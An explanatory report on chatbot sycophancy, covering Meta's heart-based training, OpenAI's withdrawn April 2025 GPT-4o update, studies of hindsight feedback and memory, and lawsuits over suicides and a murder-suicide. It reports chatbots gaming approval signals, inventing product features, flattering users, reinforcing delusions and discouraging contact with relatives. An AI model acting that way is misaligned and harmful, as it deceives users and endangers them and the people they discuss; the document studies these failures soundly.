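Two large companies soon began using real users' approval to train their models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its Llama model on the heart emojis that users can attach to its chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Users often left one as they said goodbye.

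The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in an A/B test, each on at least a million prompts. Giving the heart score a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone also became more positive and bubbly. When optimization for hearts went too far, the chatbot learned to attract them directly by ending with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

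Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of answers with a heart, the odds of returning rose by 8%. Han and colleagues call this long-term satisfaction, but they measured it by whether people were still active 8 to 14 days after they started, when most of the damage from a family quarrel would usually be still to come.

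They don't report a test for sycophancy, so the rise in hearts may have come from harmless warmth. They also warn that their heart score alone mainly captures positive tone. It sometimes penalised the chatbot even for correct refusals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case is better documented because the company withdrew its update and explained why. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of the update, which it released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since May 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds material from The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

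The first warning came in March, before the update, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails praising ChatGPT. The senders said they were having incredible conversations with it, that it understood them as no person ever had, and that it was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before.

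Any system that sorts messages by how pleased the sender is would count such an email as excellent feedback. The company noticed these emails because someone read them and found them strange.

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

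Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict votes, and that this model proved too easy to exploit. He argues that training on several rewards at once improves whichever is easiest to raise. He also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down out of frustration, but he thinks a thumbs-up is more likely to reward answers that bait users into engaging. Chatbot users always vote on answers to their own requests, and Lambert cites a remark by John Schulman, another researcher, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and judges the answer.

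OpenAI then put the candidate through its usual checks. The results of automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests on a small number of users, the company looked at votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

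The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

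The company chose its measurements over the testers' impression. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day.

OpenAI has since said that the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions first. Some people in the field suspected that the company had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert thinks it was an error in training and measurement, because the people who train behaviour at the leading companies told him they weren't trying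 to increase engagement. The distinction matters little for detection, since a developer with good intentions and the same measurements would have seen the same encouraging results.

### Who noticed the flattery

The speed of the withdrawal is a serious objection to the idea that flattery escapes notice. Outsiders noticed the flattery within days, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching that weekend, so votes and complaints may well have helped.

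But the people who complained seem to have been a different group from those in danger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who objected that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. That user was testing the chatbot with a question whose answer they already knew, much as researchers do. The joke did no harm, and the flattery was obvious to anyone who read the exchange.

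A person who asked the chatbot whether to leave her husband had no such answer to compare its reply with. If its praise persuaded her, she had no reason to join the complaints. Neither account rules out that some of the people who complained also took bad advice from the model. But both describe people who found the flattery irritating or absurd, a sign that it had failed to persuade them.

The complaints also depended on how suddenly the chatbot changed. Millions of people could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Thursday's and post about the difference. If the flattery had increased more slowly or been there from the start, users would have had less to compare.

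The version that OpenAI restored provides some evidence for this. It was a late March update, known internally as GG, and OpenAI wanted to keep its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that included GG. Public complaints had led OpenAI to remove the flattery that people found ridiculous. When GG returned as the default, its milder flattery drew no comparable outcry, though according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT went on acting as an echo chamber for some people through the spring and summer.

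In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside psychiatrists who compared the two found the new model better at detecting mental health problems. But some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

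So the measurements that had favoured HH in April now counted against a safer model. Users may have had good reasons to dislike GPT-5 that were unrelated to flattery. But a company that reduces unwarranted validation should expect to lose some approval, and will struggle to tell whether users miss the flattery or something of real value.

### Asking later

If users give their approval too early, a developer could ask for it later. OpenAI proposed something similar in its first statement after the withdrawal. It blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

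Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this idea in which raters learn how things turned out before they judge. Their argument begins with what a rating measures. When someone rates advice straight after receiving it, she has to predict how well it will work:

immediate rating ≈ expected benefit, given what she believes after the conversation

The chatbot can raise this rating by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. Training rewards both. If she rates the advice after seeing the outcome, the second route no longer works:

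hindsight rating ≈ benefit, given what happened

Since a developer can't wait years or deliberately expose people to bad outcomes, the researchers had a language model simulate the consequences. The simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot told the user, so that the chatbot gains nothing by being overly optimistic, but it doesn't have to be accurate in every detail.

Researchers trained small open models as shopping advisers. In one run with ordinary immediate feedback, simulated customers grew steadily more satisfied during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked.

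The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 5. Real value has a maximum of 1 and is negative when people buy something that fails their requirement.

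| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the ratings a developer would ordinarily see, in which the worse chatbot scores slightly higher. Only the later ratings show a clear difference between the two. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's initial satisfaction and how well they had chosen.

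This remedy suits shopping unusually well because the television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the buyer accepts the result. For the quarrel between sisters, someone would have to simulate what the sister would have done if the user had called her. The simulator could leave out the chatbot's flattering reply, but it would still have to rely on the user's description of her sister. If that description is unfair, the simulated sister will behave as badly as the user expects, and the advice to cut contact will look wise.

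Asking real users after a few months would avoid the need for a simulator. But in the experiment, people who decided not to buy learned nothing more about the product, so their second rating rested on the same information as their first. Someone who cuts contact with her sister is in a similar position. She may correctly report that her life is calmer and still have lost more than she realizes, because she never sees the reconciliation she gave up.

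Delayed ratings would probably work best for the regretted messages in the Claude data. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to report it, and asking a week later could reach some of them. Delayed ratings would help less with people who still hold the false belief. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants continued to find the sycophantic chatbot helpful, so delaying the ratings by three weeks would not have led them to complain.

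How a developer words the question may therefore matter as much as when it asks. A user who answers "Are you satisfied with the advice?" makes the same judgement as one who gives a thumbs-up. Asking whether she has spoken to her sister since, or whether anyone close to her disagreed with the decision, would collect facts that she can report accurately even if she still believes the chatbot was right. None of these studies tried such questions, and many users might reasonably refuse to discuss their families with the company months after a private conversation.

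## Why nobody outside the conversation sees it

A friend who knew both sisters might have objected before the user cut contact, if she had known about the plan. Whether anyone hears of such a plan in time depends largely on whether the person discusses the quarrel with other people or with a chatbot.

### Four places to discuss a quarrel

The user could also have written about her sister on a public forum, complained to friends in a group chat or talked to a therapist.

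| | Private chatbot conversation | Public post | Group chat | Therapist's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else is present | Nobody | Strangers, possibly the sister | Friends or relatives, some of whom may know the sister | The therapist |
| Who can object | Only the chatbot | Any reader | Any member | The therapist |
| Who has a record | The user and the company | The site and anyone who saved the post | Every member | The therapist |
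| Who has a duty to act | No professional; the company follows its own policies and local law | Moderators, if the post breaks the rules | Nobody formally, though friends may feel obliged | The therapist, if the danger is serious, under rules that vary by country |

Flattery is easiest to catch in a public post, where strangers can contradict the writer, as they did in the Reddit posts Cheng and colleagues used. Friends in a group chat are less reliable because they tend to take the user's side, but one of them may remember something she left out.

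A therapy session is about as private as a chatbot conversation, and the therapist also hears only one side of the story. But a therapist is trained to question such stories, sees the client again after she has acted, and answers to a professional body. In a chatbot conversation, the chatbot flattering the user is the only one that could object.

Nobody who knows the sister's side has access to the conversation, although it does leave a record. According to Newsday, AI companies often keep customers' chats to train new models, police have started to request them, and they can serve as evidence in civil lawsuits.

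### Answers that nobody else would get

A suspicious friend might ask the chatbot the same question from her own account, but she could easily get a different answer. Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, and the replies the user gets may also depend on the user's earlier messages or on a memory feature, which condenses past conversations into notes.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the US used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then took ten conflicts from the Reddit forum in which the writer had been judged to be in the wrong, and rewrote them so that any student might plausibly have asked about them. They gave these to five models with no background, with a student's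 conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

They estimated the effect of the background with a regression, shown here in shortened form:

y = β₁ · context + β₂ · (context × understanding) + other terms

Here y is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 otherwise, "context" is 1 if the model had background on the student, and "understanding" is the student's rating of how well the model had inferred their personality. The other terms cover gender, politics and differences between the ten conflicts. The table gives β₁ in percentage points.

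| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A friend using Gemini with a fresh account would see some criticism of the user in about 70% of replies, and might conclude that the chatbot gives frank advice. The user, whose chatbot has a profile of her, would see much less.

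The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can have this information without becoming more flattering. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information itself. Even long stretches of unrelated text raised sycophancy, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The study used everyday conflicts and excluded romantic disputes, so the size of the effect on a family rift is uncertain.

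A chatbot's memory can also mislead, and an outsider can't check it without seeing the stored notes. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the chatbot, to test whether it answers as if it remembers them. A user who writes "you remember what she did at Christmas" might get a confident yes and take it as support for their own version of events.

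Even if the user showed her friend the whole conversation, the friend might not see everything that shaped the reply. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They point out that the files ChatGPT exports contain messages that are hidden from users on screen but can influence the replies. The logs people share also often cover only part of their history.

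Researchers also lack long conversations to study. WildChat, a widely used public collection of real chats, averages only 2.5 turns per user, according to Jain and colleagues. *DelusionEval* (2026) instead gives newer models excerpts from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. It found that the models still behave in ways typical of such spirals. But the test was possible only because those 18 people realised something had gone wrong and shared their chats.

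### One case at a time

A user also can't tell whether the chatbot is giving thousands of other people the same encouragement. She may think its advice is specific to her sister and have no reason to suspect a fault in the product.

Patterns become visible when someone collects the cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. The affected people themselves submitted 95 of the reports, and others, mostly close relatives and partners, submitted 90. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its overly flattering update and ChatGPT began to draw on past chats.

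The timing is only weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that more people were using chatbots by then, and the group began collecting reports in August 2025, which may have skewed the sample towards recent cases. Still, nobody reporting a single case could have noticed the cluster. Someone whose chatbot had encouraged a family quarrel would probably not look for a support group for people with delusions.

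### What people tell a chatbot and nobody else

Surveys suggest that secrecy is common, especially among the young. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of that group, which numbered fewer than 200, 63% had told nobody about it and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers say the high rating may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter.

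Some adults also tell chatbots things they keep from other people. In a YouGov poll, 13% of US adults said they had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adult internet users in the US had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes, including entertainment. Among them, 39% had told it things they wouldn't tell other people. But 59% would still rather talk to friends and family, and only 11% preferred AI.

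These figures measure slightly different things. A teenager may hide his chatbot use but discuss the same problem with his mother, while an adult may talk openly about using ChatGPT but never mention what she asks it about her marriage. Neither question measures how often someone else read the chatbot's advice before the user acted on it.

One woman in the survey said she never complained to her friends about her arguments with her boyfriend over sex, but wrote about them to ChatGPT, which "validates my feelings with reasoning". Her friends can't tell her whether ChatGPT's reasoning is fair because they don't know about the arguments.

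She may have good reasons for not telling them. Respondents told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they didn't want to burden their families, feared being judged, or disliked gossip. A private chat also protects the person under discussion, because it doesn't spread the user's version of a quarrel among mutual friends. Someone whose partner reads her messages, or whose family would punish her for what she has to say, may be unable to ask for advice without privacy.

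Another respondent described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". If he thought the chatbot might alert somebody, he might stop telling even the chatbot. Bringing in other people therefore risks discouraging some of the disclosures it is meant to act on.

### When the chatbot claims to know the user best

A chatbot's messages can also discourage a user from telling other people about the conversation. Moore and colleagues' inventory, drawn from the chat logs, has one category for messages in which the chatbot claims to understand or support the user as nobody else does, and another for messages that dismiss evidence against the story the user prefers. Together, such messages could make a user less likely to consult her friends and more likely to discount their objections.

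Press reports include extreme examples. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists one case in which a chatbot encouraged an adult with bipolar disorder to cut off the people helping them, and another in which a mother reported that a chatbot had portrayed her son's parents as dangerous. PolitiFact, citing court records, reports that ChatGPT told Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who later died by suicide, that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In its defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

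Such open discouragement seems to be rare in ordinary use. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, only 6% of users said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking to other people, although users it had persuaded might not describe it that way. But 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, and users who feel that way may talk to other people less even if their chatbot never discourages them.

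### The person under discussion

In the same survey, 53% of users said they asked AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, and 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships. Many people must therefore have been discussed in someone else's chat without knowing it.

Suppose the sister in the example had apologised in a letter that the user didn't mention to the chatbot. A mutual friend might know about the letter, a therapist could suggest a joint session, and the sister might recognise herself in a public forum post and reply. The chatbot can ask how the sister sees things, but the answer will still come from the user.

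Memory could make the sister's position worse. If the chatbot's notes describe her as manipulative and the user asks months later whether to invite her to a birthday, the chatbot's answer may start from that description. The user can correct what the chatbot has stored about the user's own life, but the sister doesn't know there is anything to correct.

She has no practical way to complain either. She could write to the company, but she couldn't say which conversation had harmed her, and the company couldn't properly answer without revealing what the user had said in confidence.

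People discussed in private chatbot conversations may learn about them only after a disaster, if at all. *'Tell Everyone'* (Cole, 2026) describes the case of Megan Jones, whose former partner told ChatGPT that he wanted her back. ChatGPT agreed with him that getting back together was a bad idea for the time being. Those messages are public because his mother sued OpenAI after his suicide. The advice may have been reasonable, but Jones had no say in it.

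Another respondent in the survey asked a chatbot how to repair a relationship and what he had done wrong, and someone else wanted help communicating with a nine-year-old grandson. A frank answer to such questions could benefit the person being discussed as much as the user. But if the answer is flattering, that person has no way to find out.

### What relatives notice

Relatives and friends who can't read the conversation have to rely on changes in how the user behaves. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through a delusional spiral. The interviewees often began with practical tasks such as creative work, then drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. Anyone watching might have thought they were still working on the same project.

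The more visible changes included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Some participants tried to patent their ideas or contacted outsiders about them. Participants also became certain of new beliefs. The poster *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026) quotes one who recalled that "the Tao was speaking directly to me".

The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed describe similar changes. Of the 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 15.7% lost sleep. Isolation may have come up so often partly because the form for relatives had a direct question about withdrawal from real-world relationships but none about sleep. The form also had no question about which change relatives noticed first, so the percentages can't show the order in which the changes appeared.

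Loss of insight, meaning that the affected person no longer recognised that something was wrong, appeared in 54 of the 90 reports by relatives and others, compared with 21 of the 95 by affected people themselves (counts calculated from the published percentages). This supports the idea that bystanders can notice what the user can't. However, the two groups described different people, and the researchers point out that relatives may have reported the more severe or conspicuous cases. All of the reports also came from people who had already linked the trouble to a chatbot, so they exclude relatives who noticed the change but blamed stress or a new friend.

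Such signs are also much less useful for detecting ordinary harm from flattery. The user who breaks with her sister may sleep well, go to work and see her friends. She has withdrawn from one person and can explain why. She is now certain that her sister was always selfish, but people often say such things after a quarrel.

### Bringing another person in

Some companies now offer to alert somebody the user knows. OpenAI announced one such feature in May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. An adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns her that it may notify the contact, encourages her to get in touch herself, and suggests how to begin. Trained staff then review the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target. If they share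 the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes no part of the conversation.

OpenAI already sent alerts to parents who had linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager showed signs of acute distress. Neither feature covers validation, so a chatbot could tell a user every day that her family is against her without triggering an alert, unless she also showed signs of distress or talked about harming herself. The announcement gives no figures on how many people have nominated a contact or how many alerts have gone out, and no evidence on whether anyone was safer as a result.

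The adult feature also depends on the user's cooperation. She has to set it up before she is in trouble, and she can remove her contact at any time. This respects her privacy, but a user whom the chatbot has turned against her friends could remove the friend best placed to help. An alert that she couldn't switch off would avoid this, but it would also drive away people like the respondent who valued a place without "action".

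Extending the alerts to unwarranted validation would be harder. The reviewers would have only the user's side, so they might think a user escaping abuse was cutting someone off needlessly. A mistaken alert might then reveal to a relative plans she was hiding for her own safety. A suicidal message, by contrast, may justify calling a friend even before anyone knows the cause.

Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could join flagged chats directly, which would bring in a person without informing the family. For young people, RAND researchers recommend that parents and clinicians ask whether they use chatbots for advice. Clinicians may be well placed to ask, since young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots this way. Asking requires no access to the chats, but a teenager who finds the advice helpful may not think there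 is anything to report.

ChatGPT encourages the user to contact a friend before OpenAI notifies anybody, and this might also work for quarrels. Before the user cuts contact with her sister, a chatbot could suggest that she talk to somebody who knows them both, and she would decide how much to tell that person. The chatbot could do this without working out who was right. Nobody has tested whether she would follow the suggestion, and she may feel little need to if the same chatbot has just assured her she is right.

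## How the harm comes to light through relatives, reporters, clinicians and courts

OpenAI wasn't looking for harm from flattery when the best-known cases happened. In the first half of 2025, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A few warnings reached the company by chance. When Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues that June about protecting vulnerable users, some of them told him about relatives and friends who had had difficult experiences. The public learned of such cases only when a family, a reporter, a doctor or a lawyer disclosed them.

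### Relatives and the chats they find

Relatives usually read the chats after a death or a breakdown, when they first have a reason to look. Kate Fox noticed a change in her husband, Joe Ceccanti, earlier. Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The New York Times, gives her account. Ceccanti had used ChatGPT for years without trouble, but in April 2025 he became convinced that it was conscious. He began to use it compulsively and behave strangely, had a psychotic crisis in June, went into hospital twice, and died by suicide in August. Fox told the Times this in September. She and his doctors had known for months that something was wrong, but she said the doctors didn't know how to handle it.

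Chats can give relatives precise evidence about a conversation they took no part in. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that over three months ChatGPT steered their son from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism. They can date his direct question to it about ending his life to about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His mother was asleep in the same house at the time. He died 23 days later.

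The chat record is sometimes incomplete. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted some of his exchanges with ChatGPT on social media, but Legal Newsline reported that lawyers for his estate were still seeking the transcripts from his last days when they sued.

Adams is an extreme example of someone harmed by a conversation she was not part of. The dispute began as an ordinary household quarrel when she got upset that her son had switched off her printer, which seemed to him to blink whenever he walked past. The estate alleges that ChatGPT told him the printer was watching him and that his vigilance was "fully justified". Adams never had the chance to explain that the printer was an ordinary one.

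Access to the chats also determines who can tell the story. In Austin Gordon's case, the complaint against OpenAI and his former partner's account could not replace each other. The complaint, filed by his mother, runs to 59 pages and quotes years of his conversations. His former partner, Megan Jones, described him to Cole almost a year after his death as a man who put his phone face down when he was with someone.

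### Support groups and reporters

Some users recover and report the harm themselves. The Human Line Project, the support group whose 185 reports Morrin and colleagues analysed, accepts cases that involve no death or lawyer, so it can learn of milder cases and hear about them sooner. It began collecting reports within months of most of the harms that contributors dated. However, an account written from memory is weaker evidence than a transcript, and users who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to report harm.

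Users can also go straight to the developer. Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, alleges that he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide in 2025 and that the company didn't respond. He sued in May 2026, according to Tech Observer. If his account is right, a user recognised that he was in danger and told the company that could have acted, without effect.

Reporters can gather cases from many sources and publish before anyone has proved a legal claim. The largest press count comes from The New York Times, which by November 2025 had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

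Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't explain how the Times compiled this count. The interviews they describe were with OpenAI employees and mainly concern what the company did. They also don't define a crisis or say how many of the chats reporters read. They mention five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, but the count includes only three deaths. The reporters may have compiled the total before the latest suits, or left out deaths they hadn't checked themselves. Either way, the count is a minimum. It also shows only that the crises happened during the conversations, not that the conversations caused them.

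Press reports can still change what a company does. After several disturbing accounts appeared in the summer of 2025, OpenAI introduced new protections for teenagers and for users in crisis, including the parental alerts described earlier.

### What psychiatrists write down

Doctors may see a case before reporters or lawyers do, as Ceccanti's did, but they can't publicise what a patient tells them. What they learn usually becomes public only if a researcher later searches the case notes. Olsen and colleagues searched Danish psychiatric records and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

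A case appears in such a search only if the patient is already in psychiatric care or becomes ill enough to need it. Someone also has to mention the chatbot, and the psychiatrist has to consider it worth recording.

Case notes have an advantage over the other sources because a clinician writes them at the time, for treatment, with no lawsuit in mind. They also record earlier illness, which can help show whether a delusion began before the chats or grew out of them. But a clinician who notes only that the patient "uses ChatGPT a lot" leaves no record of what the chatbot wrote.

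Dividing a number like 38 by the number of patients a hospital treats gives a meaningful rate only if psychiatrists asked every patient the same question about chatbots. Otherwise, a patient who never mentioned a chatbot would count as unharmed, as would a patient who mentioned one to a doctor with no interest in the subject.

Ordinary harm from flattery would seldom appear in clinicians' notes. If the woman who broke with her sister were already seeing a therapist, the therapist might note that she had cut contact with a difficult relative and felt better for it.

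### How long a lawsuit takes

Lawsuits have produced the most detailed public evidence, and their filing dates help measure how long each harm took to become public. Most of these dates come from San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) and the plaintiffs' motion that led to it. Each delay in the table is measured from the death, or from the crisis if the plaintiff survived. "By" marks a case that may have become public before the suit.

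| Person | Harm | First public report | Suit filed | Delay from harm to suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Died 11 April 2025 | By 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 days |
| Zane Shamblin | Died July 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Amaurie Lacey | Died August 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Joe Ceccanti | Died August 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
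| Joshua Enneking | Died in or after April 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | At most 7 months |
| Allan Brooks | Delusion in May 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| Jacob Irwin | Crisis in or after April 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | At most 7 months |
| Hannah Madden | Crisis in or after April 2025 | By 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | At most 7 months |
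| Suzanne Adams | Died August 2025 | By 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Died August 2025 | By 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Austin Gordon | Dead by October 2025 | By January 2026 | January 2026 | About 3 months |
| Christian Madison | Died 9 June 2025 | July 2026 | June or July 2026 | 12 to 13 months |
| Mathias Habib | Died 22 April 2026 | By October 2026 | October 2026 | Just under 6 months |

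Most of these families sued within half a year, but Madison's took much longer. Dupré (2026) reports in Futurism that the family filed the suit in June 2026 and that AL.com, a local outlet, first reported it in July. International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* dates the filing to a Thursday shortly before the article appeared. On either account, 13 months passed before the public heard that a chatbot might have been involved in her death.

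A California man with bipolar disorder also claims that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His case can't be placed in the table without a date for the alleged harm.

The filing dates partly reflect the lawyers' plans. Two organisations filed seven suits on one day in November 2025 to show the variety of people affected, according to Meetali Jain, who founded one of them, the Tech Justice Law Project. Experience also made the lawyers faster. Her organisation prepared the Raine case over the summer of 2025, building on earlier suits against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. Families who came forward before any lawyer knew how to frame such a claim might have waited longer.

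The delays would also be longer if they were counted from the start of the trouble, which matters more for a bystander who might have helped. Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, about a month before he died, and Habib's conversations became darker in January 2026, more than three months before his death.

The table also includes only cases that have become public. A death in the summer of 2026 that takes a year to surface would not be in it yet, and some deaths from 2025 may still lead to suits. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the table shows, and no delay can be measured for harms that never become public.

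Even a few months' delay is long compared with the time between a developer's model changes. In their motion, the plaintiffs state that the first eight suits all concern GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI replaced that model as the default in August. By the time the seven suits arrived in November, most people who opened ChatGPT were talking to its successor.

They could still influence the next model. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Outsiders could hardly have learned this by testing the chatbot with single questions.

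### What the courts have decided so far

All these suits allege that ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, according to PolitiFact, the company called the death a tragedy but said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. In court, it argued that if the harm could be attributed to any cause, that cause was partly or wholly his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The Raines' lawyer called this attempt to shift liability disingenuous.

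OpenAI called the situation behind the seven November suits incredibly painful and said it was reviewing them. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real support. OpenAI didn't answer Dupré's request for comment about Madison, but International Business Times UK reports that the company disputes the family's allegations.

Courts have barely begun to test these claims. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve California cases so that one judge could manage them together, but he didn't address who was right. The twelve include every case in the table except Habib's, Madison's and the suit by Soelberg's estate. OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, and barred motions over evidence and challenges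 to the pleadings in the meantime.

Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because the estate of his mother, Adams, was already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's design caused Soelberg's suicide may be a different question from whether it caused his mother's death. A court can therefore consider harm to someone who never used the chatbot, at least when that person has been killed.

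None of the cases in the table appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, and several basic legal questions remain open. American product liability law covers products, but OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The company may also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects the chatbot's answers.

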